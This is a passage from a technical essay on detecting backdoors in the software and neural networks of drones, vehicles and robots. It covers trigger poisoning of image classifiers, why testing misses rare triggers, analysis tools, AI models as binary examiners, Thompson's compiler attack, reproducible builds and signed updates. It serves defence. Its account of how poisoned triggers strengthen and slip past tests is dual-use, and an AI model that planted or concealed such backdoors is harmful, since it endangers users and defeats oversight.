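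Adding clean copies of the poisoned images to the training data also strengthened the trigger in a small image classifier. The poisoned images showed handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When trained without clean copies, the classifier misread 9.8 percent of other patched digits as 7. When trained with copies that had no patch and the correct labels, it misread 60.5 percent.

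Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data help the network link the trigger to the attacker's answer by providing a contrast. Every example in the poisoned set has both, so nothing in that set shows that the answer depends on the trigger. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show this. In line with this explanation, unrelated clean data did not produce the effect on their own.

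The experiments used small models, and nobody has reported the effect in a robot or a vehicle. But a carmaker that adds a supplier's pictures to its own large collection creates this kind of contrast. Testing the supplier's data separately could give the carmaker false confidence, so it would also have to test the network trained on the combined data.

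## Why testing misses a trigger and what other examination can find

A test can expose a hidden function, whether in a neural network or in ordinary code, only if the test includes the trigger. The chance that testing will include it depends on how rare the trigger is and how many tests the engineers run.

### The chance of missing

If one random test meets the trigger with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all miss is:

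(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose hidden code compares a 32-bit number in its input with one fixed value. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random value has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching. A tester who tries a million random values a second will need about 72 minutes on average to find the match. After 72 minutes there is still a 37 percent chance of having missed it, and the tester needs about three and a half hours to bring that down to 5 percent. If the number has 64 bits, the average rises to about 585,000 years.

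Test flights are too slow to repeat often enough to reliably find a rare trigger. If a trigger fires in one flight out of 10,000, a thousand test flights have a 90 percent chance of missing it. A fleet that makes a thousand flights a day would probably set off the same trigger within two weeks of entering service.

Simulators let engineers test more of the conditions that could set off a trigger, but not all of them. To look for a date trigger, engineers can run the software with its clock set to each day of the next ten years. That takes about 3,650 runs, or about an hour at one run a second. But if the trigger also requires the drone to be in a particular 100-metre square within a region 100 kilometres by 100 kilometres, there are 3.65 billion combinations, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 116 years. The engineers would also have to guess that date and position were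 the conditions to vary.

### What a clean test record proves

When a system passes n tests without a failure, engineers usually use the rule of three to estimate how high its failure rate could still be. The chance of n passes in a row at failure rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a drone completes 300 flights without a fault, its failure rate is below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run of 300 less than one time in twenty.

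The rule assumes that later flights resemble the test flights, and an attacker chooses a trigger that breaks this assumption. Suppose the payload runs on every flight from March 1, 2028, and testing ends in 2027. No test flight would meet the trigger. A million clean test flights would lower the bound to three in a million, but that bound would apply only to flights before March 1, and every flight from then on would meet the trigger.

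### Looking inside the program

More tests of the same kind cannot solve this problem, so a defender has to examine the code.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reverse engineering | The compiled program and an expert's time | An explanation of what the code does | Size; the analyst's own mistakes |
| Version comparison | Two versions, one of them trusted | A list of changes | A backdoor that is in both versions |
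| Static analysis | The program, without running it | A list of suspicious places | Triggers that do not fit the expected pattern |
| Symbolic execution | The program and a description of what must not happen | An input that makes it happen | Too many paths; hashes |
| Fuzzing | A program that runs, and sample inputs | Inputs that cause odd behaviour | Triggers the fuzzer cannot reach or control |

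Manual reverse engineering is the oldest of these methods. Thomas and Francillon wrote in 2018 that analysts were still finding the vast majority of real backdoors this way. A compiler discards the names and structure that make source code readable, so the analyst has to work out what each function is for. Firmware can be harder to analyze than ordinary software. *Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes images that run directly on the hardware with no separate operating system, so an analyst may not even know where in the code execution begins. But a person can recognize the purpose of what they find. For example, an analyst can look up a list of coordinates on a map and see that they mark a competitor's workshop.

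#### Comparing versions

Dragon Sector saved work by comparing software from working and stopped trains. A buyer who trusts an earlier release can compare an update with it, but a routine update changes a lot of code.

Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could sort through the changes in a software update. They took successive releases of six open-source programs and infected copies of each new release with ransomware, a remote-control program or software for attacking servers. The malware started only when it received an input that nobody would enter in normal use. A conventional tool listed the functions that had changed, an average of about 117 per update. The model summarized each function and graded how sensitive its actions were, such as opening network connections or overwriting files. It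 then judged the whole update from the highest-graded functions.

With GPT-5 mini, a small model, the method caught 64 percent of the infected updates, and 98 percent of the updates it flagged were infected. The 98 percent figure overstates how reliable its alarms would be in practice, because three quarters of the updates in the test were infected. The published numbers imply about four false alarms among 98 clean updates. If one real update in a thousand were malicious, then among 10,000 updates the method would catch about six of the ten malicious ones and raise about 390 false alarms.

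Udeshi and colleagues report that the method also identified the backdoor functions in XZ Utils. It might do less well on a drone, because the grades are higher for behaviour typical of computer malware, such as opening connections or encrypting files. A payload that moves a waypoint by 50 metres does neither.

#### Static analysis

Stringer is a tool that looks for fixed text, such as a secret password, that a program compares with its input and that must match before certain code can run. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) tested Stringer on 17 programs with backdoors. Seven backdoors were authentic, most of them from routers, and the researchers had planted the other ten. Stringer detected part of the trigger in only four programs and left the analyst an average of 308 pieces of text to check per program. However, it was almost 2,000 times faster than the researchers'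 own fuzzing tool.

Another tool, HumIDIFy, identifies what kind of service a program provides and compares the program's features with those the service should need. It can flag a web server that uses a type of network connection web servers don't need, but it can't flag a secret password, because web servers normally check passwords.

An inspector could apply the same idea to a sensor by listing every place where its firmware reads the date, the position or the serial number. Some of these reads would be expected, since a lidar has to timestamp its data. But a lidar has little reason to handle points differently on different days of the year, so any code that did so would deserve an explanation.

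#### Symbolic execution

A symbolic execution tool runs the program on an unknown, x, instead of a particular input, and records what must be true of x for the program to reach each point. If a branch requires x to equal a certain 64-bit number, the tool can read the number off the condition immediately, instead of running random tests for 585,000 years.

Firmalice, a tool built by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, used this method to look for ways around the login on three devices. An analyst first had to specify an action that only a logged-in user should be able to take, such as viewing a camera's pictures. Firmalice discarded code unrelated to that action and searched the rest for inputs that led to it. If an attacker could work out such an input from the firmware, the tool reported a backdoor.

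Firmalice found a fixed username and password in a security camera in 31 minutes, and a backdoor in an office printer in about 12 hours. It found nothing in an electricity meter, although a researcher had described a backdoor there at a conference. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues assumed that Firmalice had made a mistake. They went through the code by hand, tried the attack on a real meter, and discovered that they had misunderstood the talk. The secret credentials worked only for somebody who had already logged in with valid ones. The researchers had picked devices with reported backdoors, so the experiment does not show how often Firmalice would raise false alarms on ordinary firmware.

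The method is hard to apply to large programs because each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can produce a billion paths. It also fails when a program checks a hash of the input, because solving for the input would mean reversing the hash. Firmalice treated a single possible answer as the sign of a built-in secret, so it would have missed a backdoor that opened for any number divisible by ten.

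For a drone, the analyst would have to define the forbidden outcome without reference to a login. A rule that the motors must never stop in flight would be too strict, because the drone may have good reasons to stop them, such as a jammed propeller. An attacker could disguise a trigger as any exception the rule allows.

#### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach a new part, and vary those further. Some also split a long comparison into single bytes. The program then checks the second byte only once the first is right, so the fuzzer can detect each correct byte. The figure of 585,000 years therefore applies only to blind guessing. A 64-bit value has eight bytes with 256 possibilities each, so a fuzzer working on the right part of the input needs at most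 2,048 guesses.

Fuzzers normally look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. Kokkonis and colleagues designed ROSA to look for inconsistent behavior instead. ROSA spends a minute collecting ordinary inputs, then fuzzes the program for hours. It pairs each new input with the stored one that takes the most similar route through the code, and compares the requests the program makes to the operating system in each case. Two wrong passwords should lead to the same requests. If one of them opens a command window with full privileges, ROSA reports it.

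On the 17 programs, ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. It produced an average of seven reports per program for a person to check, at about two minutes each. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never hit the trigger. ROSA found every backdoor at least once, but it found the one in a Belkin router only after the researchers supplied sample inputs aimed at the web address, where the trigger was. It missed that backdoor in all ten runs with standard samples, and an inspector of unknown firmware would not know where to aim the samples.

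Kokkonis and colleagues left XZ Utils out of the test because its trigger requires a valid signature. A nearly correct signature fails the same way as a random one, so the fuzzer gets no feedback to guide it toward a valid one.

A trigger in an autonomous system may depend on the date or the system's position, which a fuzzer does not vary unless the testers simulate them. ROSA also depends on the payload making unusual requests to the operating system. The lidar payload at Duke changed points in data that the sensor was going to send anyway, so ROSA might detect no difference. Its current version works only on Linux programs for Intel-type processors, which rules out much of the firmware in sensors and motor controllers.

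For devices that do have a login, fuzzing has improved on Firmalice. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Authentication Maze*, built a tool that finds the password check automatically by comparing what the program does after a successful and a failed login. It detected all 14 known login bypasses in firmware from 32 network devices and found six new ones in the latest versions. One bypass it found used a request that mixed two login methods, and each routine left the check to the other. Nobody can tell from the code whether a programmer overlooked this combination or intended it.

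### AI models as examiners

All these methods still need a specialist to run them or judge their output. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) measured how well AI agents could do the whole job alone. One of the researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, belongs to Dragon Sector and had worked on the Polish trains. The team planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave the agents free analysis tools but no source code. In most tasks, an agent succeeded only if it named the exact place where the backdoor began.

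Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 49 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44 percent. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28 percent of the time.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It searched for code that could run system commands, traced one such command to a function that read an undocumented field in web requests, and confirmed that the server used this function. The function's name, still legible in the file, mentioned a debug header, which made the backdoor easier to find.

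In another program, Opus 4.6 came across a planted function that ran any command sent to it over the network. It classified the function as probably a normal feature, since the original program also runs scripts, and did not check where the command came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described in detail how one setting could be used to run commands, although the program only reads that setting as a number.

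Later results on the project's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 percent with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9 percent at its default setting. The newer GPT-5.4 found only 18 percent, even with extra effort. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if a tool raised no false alarms on 33 different clean programs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent by the rule of three. Grabowski and colleagues want that rate to be below 0.001 percent before anyone relies on such a tool.

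#### What newer models have changed

More recent models read compiled code about as well as good human analysts, at least in small programs. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models two puzzle programs that people had already analysed, and graded every written analysis on the same seven points. On both programs, statistical tests showed that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were each no more than one point worse than the best group of humans. The models were also much faster. These scores don't measure how often the models would find a backdoor, because the models had a description of each puzzle and knew there was something to solve.

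Large programs remain a problem. The best models jumped around the code, read as much of it as they could and seldom returned to a function, whereas people often did. The models' strategy works only if the code fits into their working memory. Doria and colleagues checked whether 4,000 real programs would fit into a memory of a million tokens (short pieces of text). Depending on the type of program, between 1.9 and 39.1 percent were too big, even after a tool had translated them into a compact, readable form.

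Experience with real firmware is mixed. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes AI agents that searched firmware images for security flaws. One agent wrongly reported blank Bluetooth encryption keys as a flaw. The agents needed people to check their findings, and one asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic. They also ran short of working memory, although the images were small.

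Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model could reverse-engineer closed-source software and find ways to exploit it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that outsiders cannot tell how typical the published successes are without knowing the false-alarm rate in the model's unfiltered output. It also says such models will probably do worst on firmware and industrial control software, which least resemble the popular programs in their training data.

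Success at finding exploitable bugs may not fully carry over to backdoors. A model can prove that a bug is real by exploiting it, but to recognize a backdoor it has to judge whether a function that works perfectly belongs in the code, a judgment that Opus 4.6 got wrong. Still, buyers who could never have afforded a team of reverse engineers can now get a cheap initial analysis of a firmware image. An expert can investigate whatever the model flags, but a clean report is weak evidence that the firmware is safe.

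### Why no tool can settle every case

Better models will not remove all doubt. In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to what their code looks like. According to it, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into one group or the other.

No detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop a drone's motors in flight. If such a detector existed, it could also be used to find out whether any other program, A, ever finishes. Someone could write a new program that first runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, stops the motors, and use the detector to check whether the new program ever stops them. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

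The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, far more than any computer could check one by one.

The theorem still allows a tool to give correct answers about many programs, if it may sometimes answer "unknown". The programs in industrial controllers of the kind that Stuxnet attacked suit such tools because they are fairly short and run in a fixed cycle. In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) searched such programs for hidden sabotage with a tool that reasons about all possible inputs at once. One malicious program contained a block that compared two numbers correctly unless the first was 12, in which case it entered an endless loop and froze the controller.

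The tool detected all 30 malicious programs in a public collection and returned the value that triggered each one. It proved that 29 of 30 harmless programs contained no sabotage of this kind and returned "unknown" for the other. Disguising the trigger, for example by writing 12 as 5 + 7, did not prevent detection, because the tool analyzes what the code computes rather than how it is written.

On another collection it found 149 of 150 malicious programs. It found only 73 of 150 in a later version of that collection, where many of the endless loops kept squaring a number and the calculations became too hard to finish. It still found all 50 programs triggered by a timer, a kind of trigger that would suit a sealed machine.

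Such a proof covers only what the tool checks. The tool that Dantas and colleagues used checks for programs that freeze and for violations of rules an engineer has written down, such as that two valves must never open together. A payload that finishes on time and breaks none of the listed rules would pass.

A buyer can also refuse to treat "unknown" as harmless and ask the supplier to simplify the code until the tool gives a definite answer. This is reasonable for a short program that controls the brakes, but not yet realistic for a driverless car's perception software.

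## Tracing software from source to machine

Source code is easier to examine than a compiled program, but reading it only helps if the program in the machine was really built from it, which was not the case in the SolarWinds attack. Engineers have developed several ways to prove that a program came from particular source code, though an attack from 1984 shows why this is harder than it sounds.

### Thompson's compiler

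When he received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor that appears in no source code. He used the compiler for the C language, which is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. He added two rules to it:

- When the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a password chosen by Thompson as well as the correct one.
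- When the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both rules.

Thompson compiled this altered source code once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both rules from the source. Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still had the rules and would copy them into every later version. Thompson said he had read about the idea in an Air Force report he could no longer identify, which was Karger and Schell's evaluation of Multics.

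*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) points out that the attack needs at least two triggers, one to do the damage and another to copy the backdoor into new versions of the compiler. If programmers change the compiler so much that the second trigger no longer activates, the backdoor disappears the next time they compile the compiler. An attacker can add spare triggers, but each one adds code that somebody could find.

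Thompson's own version had a bug that made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The people using it noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but Thompson is not sure they ever realized what it was.

Criminals have since used a simpler form of the attack that does not copy itself. In 2015 they persuaded app developers to install a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to the apps it built. The security firm FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps. A tampered compiler could detect a drone's flight software and add a date check that reviewers of the source code would not see.

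### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer is to test the suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one. The programmer Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and named it diverse double-compiling.

Write c(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from source code s. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code s with itself. The test then has four steps:

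1. Compile s with A and check that the result is A again. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but a failure would reveal a wrong setting or a missing file before the real test.
2. Compile s with the unrelated compiler T. This gives a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B. This gives c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit for bit.

B and A will be different files, because T and A translate code differently. They may also run on different types of processor. But if A was built faithfully from s, both files follow the same rules, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Two compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different files, but both files will print 4. If A contains a rule that is not in s, neither B nor c(s, B) will have that rule, so the comparison in step 4 will fail.

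(If A came from a different compiler, step 2 uses that compiler's source code instead of A's.)

The test requires that T support every language feature that s uses and that the compiler described by s be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The computer and program that make the comparison must also be trustworthy. T may contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not affect this test. An attacker therefore has to corrupt A and every compiler that the defender might use as T, and the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one in private.

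Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, a large compiler in everyday use, and another was a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. As far as he knows, the first public use by anyone else was on the compiler in GNU Mes, a small program from which developers can build an entire operating system. The Mes developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that three versions of one compiler are not very diverse.

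Passing the test shows only that the compiler's source code accurately describes what the compiler does, so the compiler could still be harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to their programs that reported on how the programs ran. Wheeler cites this as an example of what his test would typically miss. The test also requires the compiler's source code, so a manufacturer that buys a closed-source compiler for its motor controllers cannot run the test.

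### Reproducible builds

Most attackers will find it easier to tamper with one build than with a compiler. Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether a build has been tampered with. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files, bit for bit. The developer records the source version, the tools and the settings. Other people then repeat the build and compare their files with the published ones.

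When two builds of the same source code differ, the cause is usually harmless. Many programs include the time of the build or the name of the folder where it took place, so two untampered builds made a minute apart may not match. Programmers have to remove these differences before a mismatch can serve as a warning of tampering.

#### How much software is reproducible

Debian, one of the major Linux distributions and the basis of Ubuntu, has removed most of them. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, forky, were reproducible, as were 97.7 percent of those for 64-bit ARM processors, which are common in robots and drones. That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software would block new packages that cannot be reproduced and new versions of existing packages that have stopped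 being reproducible. Debian allows exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

These figures come from rebuilds that copy the original conditions as closely as possible. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work, found that 95.4 percent of forky's packages for PC processors came out identical in a harsher test that deliberately varies the conditions.

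Even when a high percentage of packages are reproducible, an attacker still has many places to hide code. Levsen gives the example of a computer with 2,268 packages, 60 of which were not reproducible. The percentage was lower for security updates to the current stable release, at 82.7 percent for PC processors. Only 15 of those packages were not reproducible, but people install security updates in a hurry.

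Software written in Python, which is popular in robotics and machine learning, is much further behind. A July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study of 12,180 popular Python releases. Two automatic tools tried to rebuild them, and only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of the rebuilds were identical to the published files. The study also presents a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source code, it matched 60.2 and 78.9 percent to the published files. But a user who accepts such a match has to trust the program's rules about what is harmless.

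Software can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when they came out. Only 83 percent could still be built, and the rest failed mostly because some component had disappeared from the internet. Of the versions that could be built, 94 percent were identical to the originals, so about 78 percent of the total were still reproducible. A drone may stay in service for longer than these apps had existed, so to keep its firmware reproducible, the manufacturer would have to archive every tool and component that went into it.

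#### Firmware

OpenWrt, open-source firmware for home routers, has been fully reproducible since around the middle of 2026, according to Gingerich (2026), in *OpenWrt is reproducible! How we got there and what we learned*. One of the last obstacles was a signature made with a fake key, which protected nothing. Spooren (2026), in *Disabling fake signing of firmware images*, found a way to leave it out, and the images for one type of ARM processor became reproducible. In November, Reproducible Builds (2026) rebuilt all 151 test images of coreboot, open-source firmware that starts up PCs, with no differences.

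The most relevant figure for drones and robots may be the one for Yocto, a set of tools manufacturers use to assemble their own versions of Linux. In an April test by the Yocto Project (2026), 12,732 of 12,733 packages were identical across builds. However, Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds* warns that the guarantee covers only the core and ends as soon as a manufacturer adds its own layer. Almost every product has such a layer, which would contain the code that flies the drone.

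There seems to be no public count of how much car or drone firmware is reproducible. The closest evidence covers companies in general. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) scored nine companies' adoption of security tasks from 0 to 1. The average was 0.97 for automatic security scanning but 0.03 for reproducible builds, which no company had fully adopted. The companies saw the value of reproducible builds but had not found the time and resources to build everything more than once.

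#### Who does the rebuilding

A reproducible build protects users only if someone other than the developer repeats it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, and that users benefit only if their software warns them about a mismatch or refuses the file. Levsen, who presented Debian's rebuilding service, asked "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and called for more people to run their own services.

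The verifiers should also use different compilers where they can. If they all rebuild a program with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same backdoored file, and the comparison will not reveal the backdoor.

#### When the release differs from the repository

XZ Utils could already be built reproducibly, but that alone would not have exposed its backdoor, because everyone who rebuilt the program from the tampered release package would have got the same malicious library.

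In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025), a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposes building a program twice, once from the release package and once from the public repository, and comparing the finished programs. The XZ backdoor would have made the two programs differ, while harmless additions to the release should not. Malka explains that comparing the package and repository directly raises too many false alarms, because maintainers often have good reasons to add manual pages and ready-made setup scripts to a release.

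NixOS could not have built XZ from the repository at first, because the tools needed for that come in compressed files that XZ has to unpack. Malka's second build therefore takes place later, when those tools are available.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests running each phase of a build in isolation, which would have kept the code hidden in XZ's test files out of the finished library even if no one had suspected the files. If XZ's users had adopted either measure in advance, Jia Tan might have found another route, but would probably have had to put the activating code in the repository, where volunteers were more likely to read it.

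### Signed provenance

Customers who cannot repeat a build can ask for a signed record of it. in-toto is a widely used system for making such records. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, such as fetching the source, compiling and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a list of its input and output files and their hashes. The customer's software then checks that the right people signed and that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. This check would detect a file replaced between compiling and packaging.

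SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can rely on a build record:

| SLSA build level | What the producer must do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply a record of how the program was built | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | Have a hosted build service create and sign it | Someone who takes over a build may be able to interfere with the record |
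| 3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach | Someone who controls the build service itself can sign a false record |

Such a record would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack if the build computer had made it by listing its files before and after the build. The attackers' program restored the original source file after the build, so the record would have shown only the official source code and the corrupted program, with no sign of the swap. Level 3 would have made the attack harder because each build runs in a fresh environment, so a program left behind by an intruder does not survive to the next build. If the build is reproducible, an in-toto plan can also require two separate builders to produce the same hash, which would have exposed the attack unless both were compromised.

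SolarWinds adopted in-toto during its recovery, according to a white paper from Uptane, a project that secures updates for vehicles. Few companies seem to have done the same. The nine companies in the 2025 study had an average score of 0.08 for supplying provenance to customers.

### Public signing logs

A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like the owner's. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, deals with this partly by avoiding long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a searchable public log.

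The log is built so that its operator cannot quietly change or delete an entry. It hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, which other people have already copied. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of n entries by supplying only about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

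The owner of a signing identity has to check the log for misuse. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should log every file they publish, so that they can spot entries they did not make. This would expose a thief who logged a signature, but a thief who did not would go undetected unless devices rejected files missing from the log. A sealed machine can check a proof that comes with the file, but it cannot find out if the owner disowns the signature a week later.

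*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) suggests that public logs would have made the XZ backdoor much harder to activate covertly. That seems too optimistic, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases and the log would have contained a normal entry by an authorized maintainer. The log might still have helped investigators afterwards.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, usually with each one's version, supplier and hash. The manufacturer writes it, often with a tool that scans the code, and the customer checks it against lists of known problems.

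A list of a product's software components is mainly useful after somebody has found a backdoor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. When the backdoor in XZ Utils became public in March 2024, a robot maker with up-to-date lists could have searched them for the two compromised versions in minutes. A maker without lists would have had to open up its products or ask every supplier. Owners of sealed machines can also use the list to identify which units a technician has to visit.

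The list would not have revealed either backdoor beforehand. XZ Utils would have appeared on it as an ordinary compression library, and Orion's list would have been the same with or without the attackers' code. A list can also be incomplete, particularly if a sensor supplier delivers its firmware as one finished file and the manufacturer enters it as a single item. Even a complete list helps only if somebody reads it, and the nine companies scored 0.03 for using the lists they received. Some governments still require suppliers to provide them.

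### Updates that survive a stolen key

An ordinary update system relies on one signing key, so anyone who steals it can compromise every device. The Update Framework (TUF) divides the work among several kinds of key. The root keys sign the list of other valid keys. The targets keys sign the list of genuine files and their hashes. A third kind is used to sign a record of which versions of the lists belong together, and a fourth to sign a statement, every few hours or days, that the lists are current. The last two have to be on the server because the server uses them constantly, but the company can keep the root and targets keys offline, for example in a safe.

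An attacker who takes over such a server cannot add their own files, but can hold back new updates by signing fresh confirmations of the old lists until the information signed with the offline keys expires. The company can also require several signatures for the important lists. Suppose each of five keys has a 5 percent chance of being stolen. If one key is enough to sign, an attacker has about a 23 percent chance of being able to do so. If three are needed, the chance falls to about 0.12 percent. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all five keys were in the same office.

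#### Uptane

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain dozens of small computers that need different updates. It uses two sources of signed information, an image repository and a director. The image repository lists every genuine firmware image and relies mainly on offline keys. The director selects the images a particular vehicle should install, and signs its instructions online because they differ from car to car. A computer that makes the full set of checks installs an image only if the information from both sources matches.

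Someone who hacks the director can therefore choose only among genuine images. They could still send a car versions that do not work together, but not new code. The smallest computers in a vehicle may lack the power for full checks, in which case they verify only the director's signature and rely on a larger computer in the same vehicle for the rest. An attacker who controlled both the director and that larger computer could therefore install malicious code on the smaller ones.

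According to Uptane's white paper, a number of carmakers had used Uptane for about five years. But *Advancing Automotive Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) finds that gaps remain in tracing where vehicle software comes from. Uptane delivers the file that the manufacturer signed, so if a corrupted build put a backdoor in that file, Uptane delivers the backdoor to every car. The white paper therefore proposes Scudo, which combines Uptane with in-toto. Most of the checking happens before the update reaches the car, and the car receives signed confirmation that it was done.

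A drone that gets its updates from a technician's laptop could use the same checks, provided it has a reliable clock. Without one, it cannot tell whether the lists have expired, and someone could give it an old but genuine version with a known flaw.

### Signing a neural network

A machine's neural networks need the same protection, since anyone who can replace the weights file can change how the machine behaves. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a tool for signing models, which it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list, normally through Sigstore. A carmaker that downloads a pretrained network can then check that the weights are the ones the publisher signed.

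If a neural backdoor was already in the model when the publisher signed it, the signature covers the backdoor along with the other weights. To trace the backdoor further back, the carmaker would need signed records of the training data, the training program, and any earlier model the publisher started from. These records would at least show which data sets were combined, which matters because clean data can strengthen a backdoor that is too weak to notice in the poisoned data alone.

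The equivalent of an independent rebuild would be to train the network again and compare the weights. This is expensive, and the weights often differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the training. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

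An exact repeat of the training run would also have to start from the same random numbers. The customer should have a say in choosing them, because in one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, the attacker tampers only with those numbers.

### Which control would have caught which attack

The table sets the entry points from earlier in the supply chain against these controls. It assumes that somebody actually makes the checks.

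| Entry point | Independent rebuild | Signed provenance | Public signing log | Bill of materials | TUF or Uptane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or insider | No | Records who approved the change | No | No | No |
| Component supplier | Only if the source is available and clean | Only if the supplier provides it | No | Finds affected products later | No |
| Open-source dependency (XZ Utils) | Exposes it if one build starts from the repository | Stops it if releases must come from the repository | No | Finds affected products later | No |
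| Build system (SolarWinds) | Exposes it | Only if the attackers cannot corrupt every builder | No | No | No |
| Stolen signing key | Exposes a file that does not match the source | Stops it if the thief cannot forge the record | Exposes it if devices require an entry | No | Stops it if enough other keys are safe |
| Poisoned update server | Exposes a substituted file | Stops a file without a valid record | Stops a file without a valid entry | No | Stops it if the offline keys are safe |
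| Factory or shipment | Exposes it if someone reads out the firmware | Same | No | No | No |

Independently rebuilding the software works best, but the nine companies had hardly adopted the practice. A rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, and it would also have exposed the XZ backdoor if somebody had used Malka's method.

Whether TUF protects against a poisoned update server depends on what the attackers can access. It would stop someone who could only replace files. In the ASUS case, the malicious file had a valid signature, so the attackers may have reached the signing process as well as the server. TUF would then have helped only if the keys needed to defeat it were kept out of their reach. Too little is public about the fake Qbase update from Quantum Systems to say what would have stopped it.

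None of the controls does much about a dishonest manufacturer, because provenance shows only that the shipped program matches its source and went through the approved process. A lidar company could write a trigger into its own source code, have a second employee approve the change, build the program reproducibly at SLSA level 3, log the signature and deliver the program through Uptane, and it would pass every check.

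Somebody still has to read the source code, but many suppliers of vehicle parts won't show it to their customers. A buyer could ask for an independent laboratory to review and rebuild the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash of the resulting firmware. The buyer could then compare that hash with the hash of the firmware in the delivered machines.

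## Checking the code a machine runs

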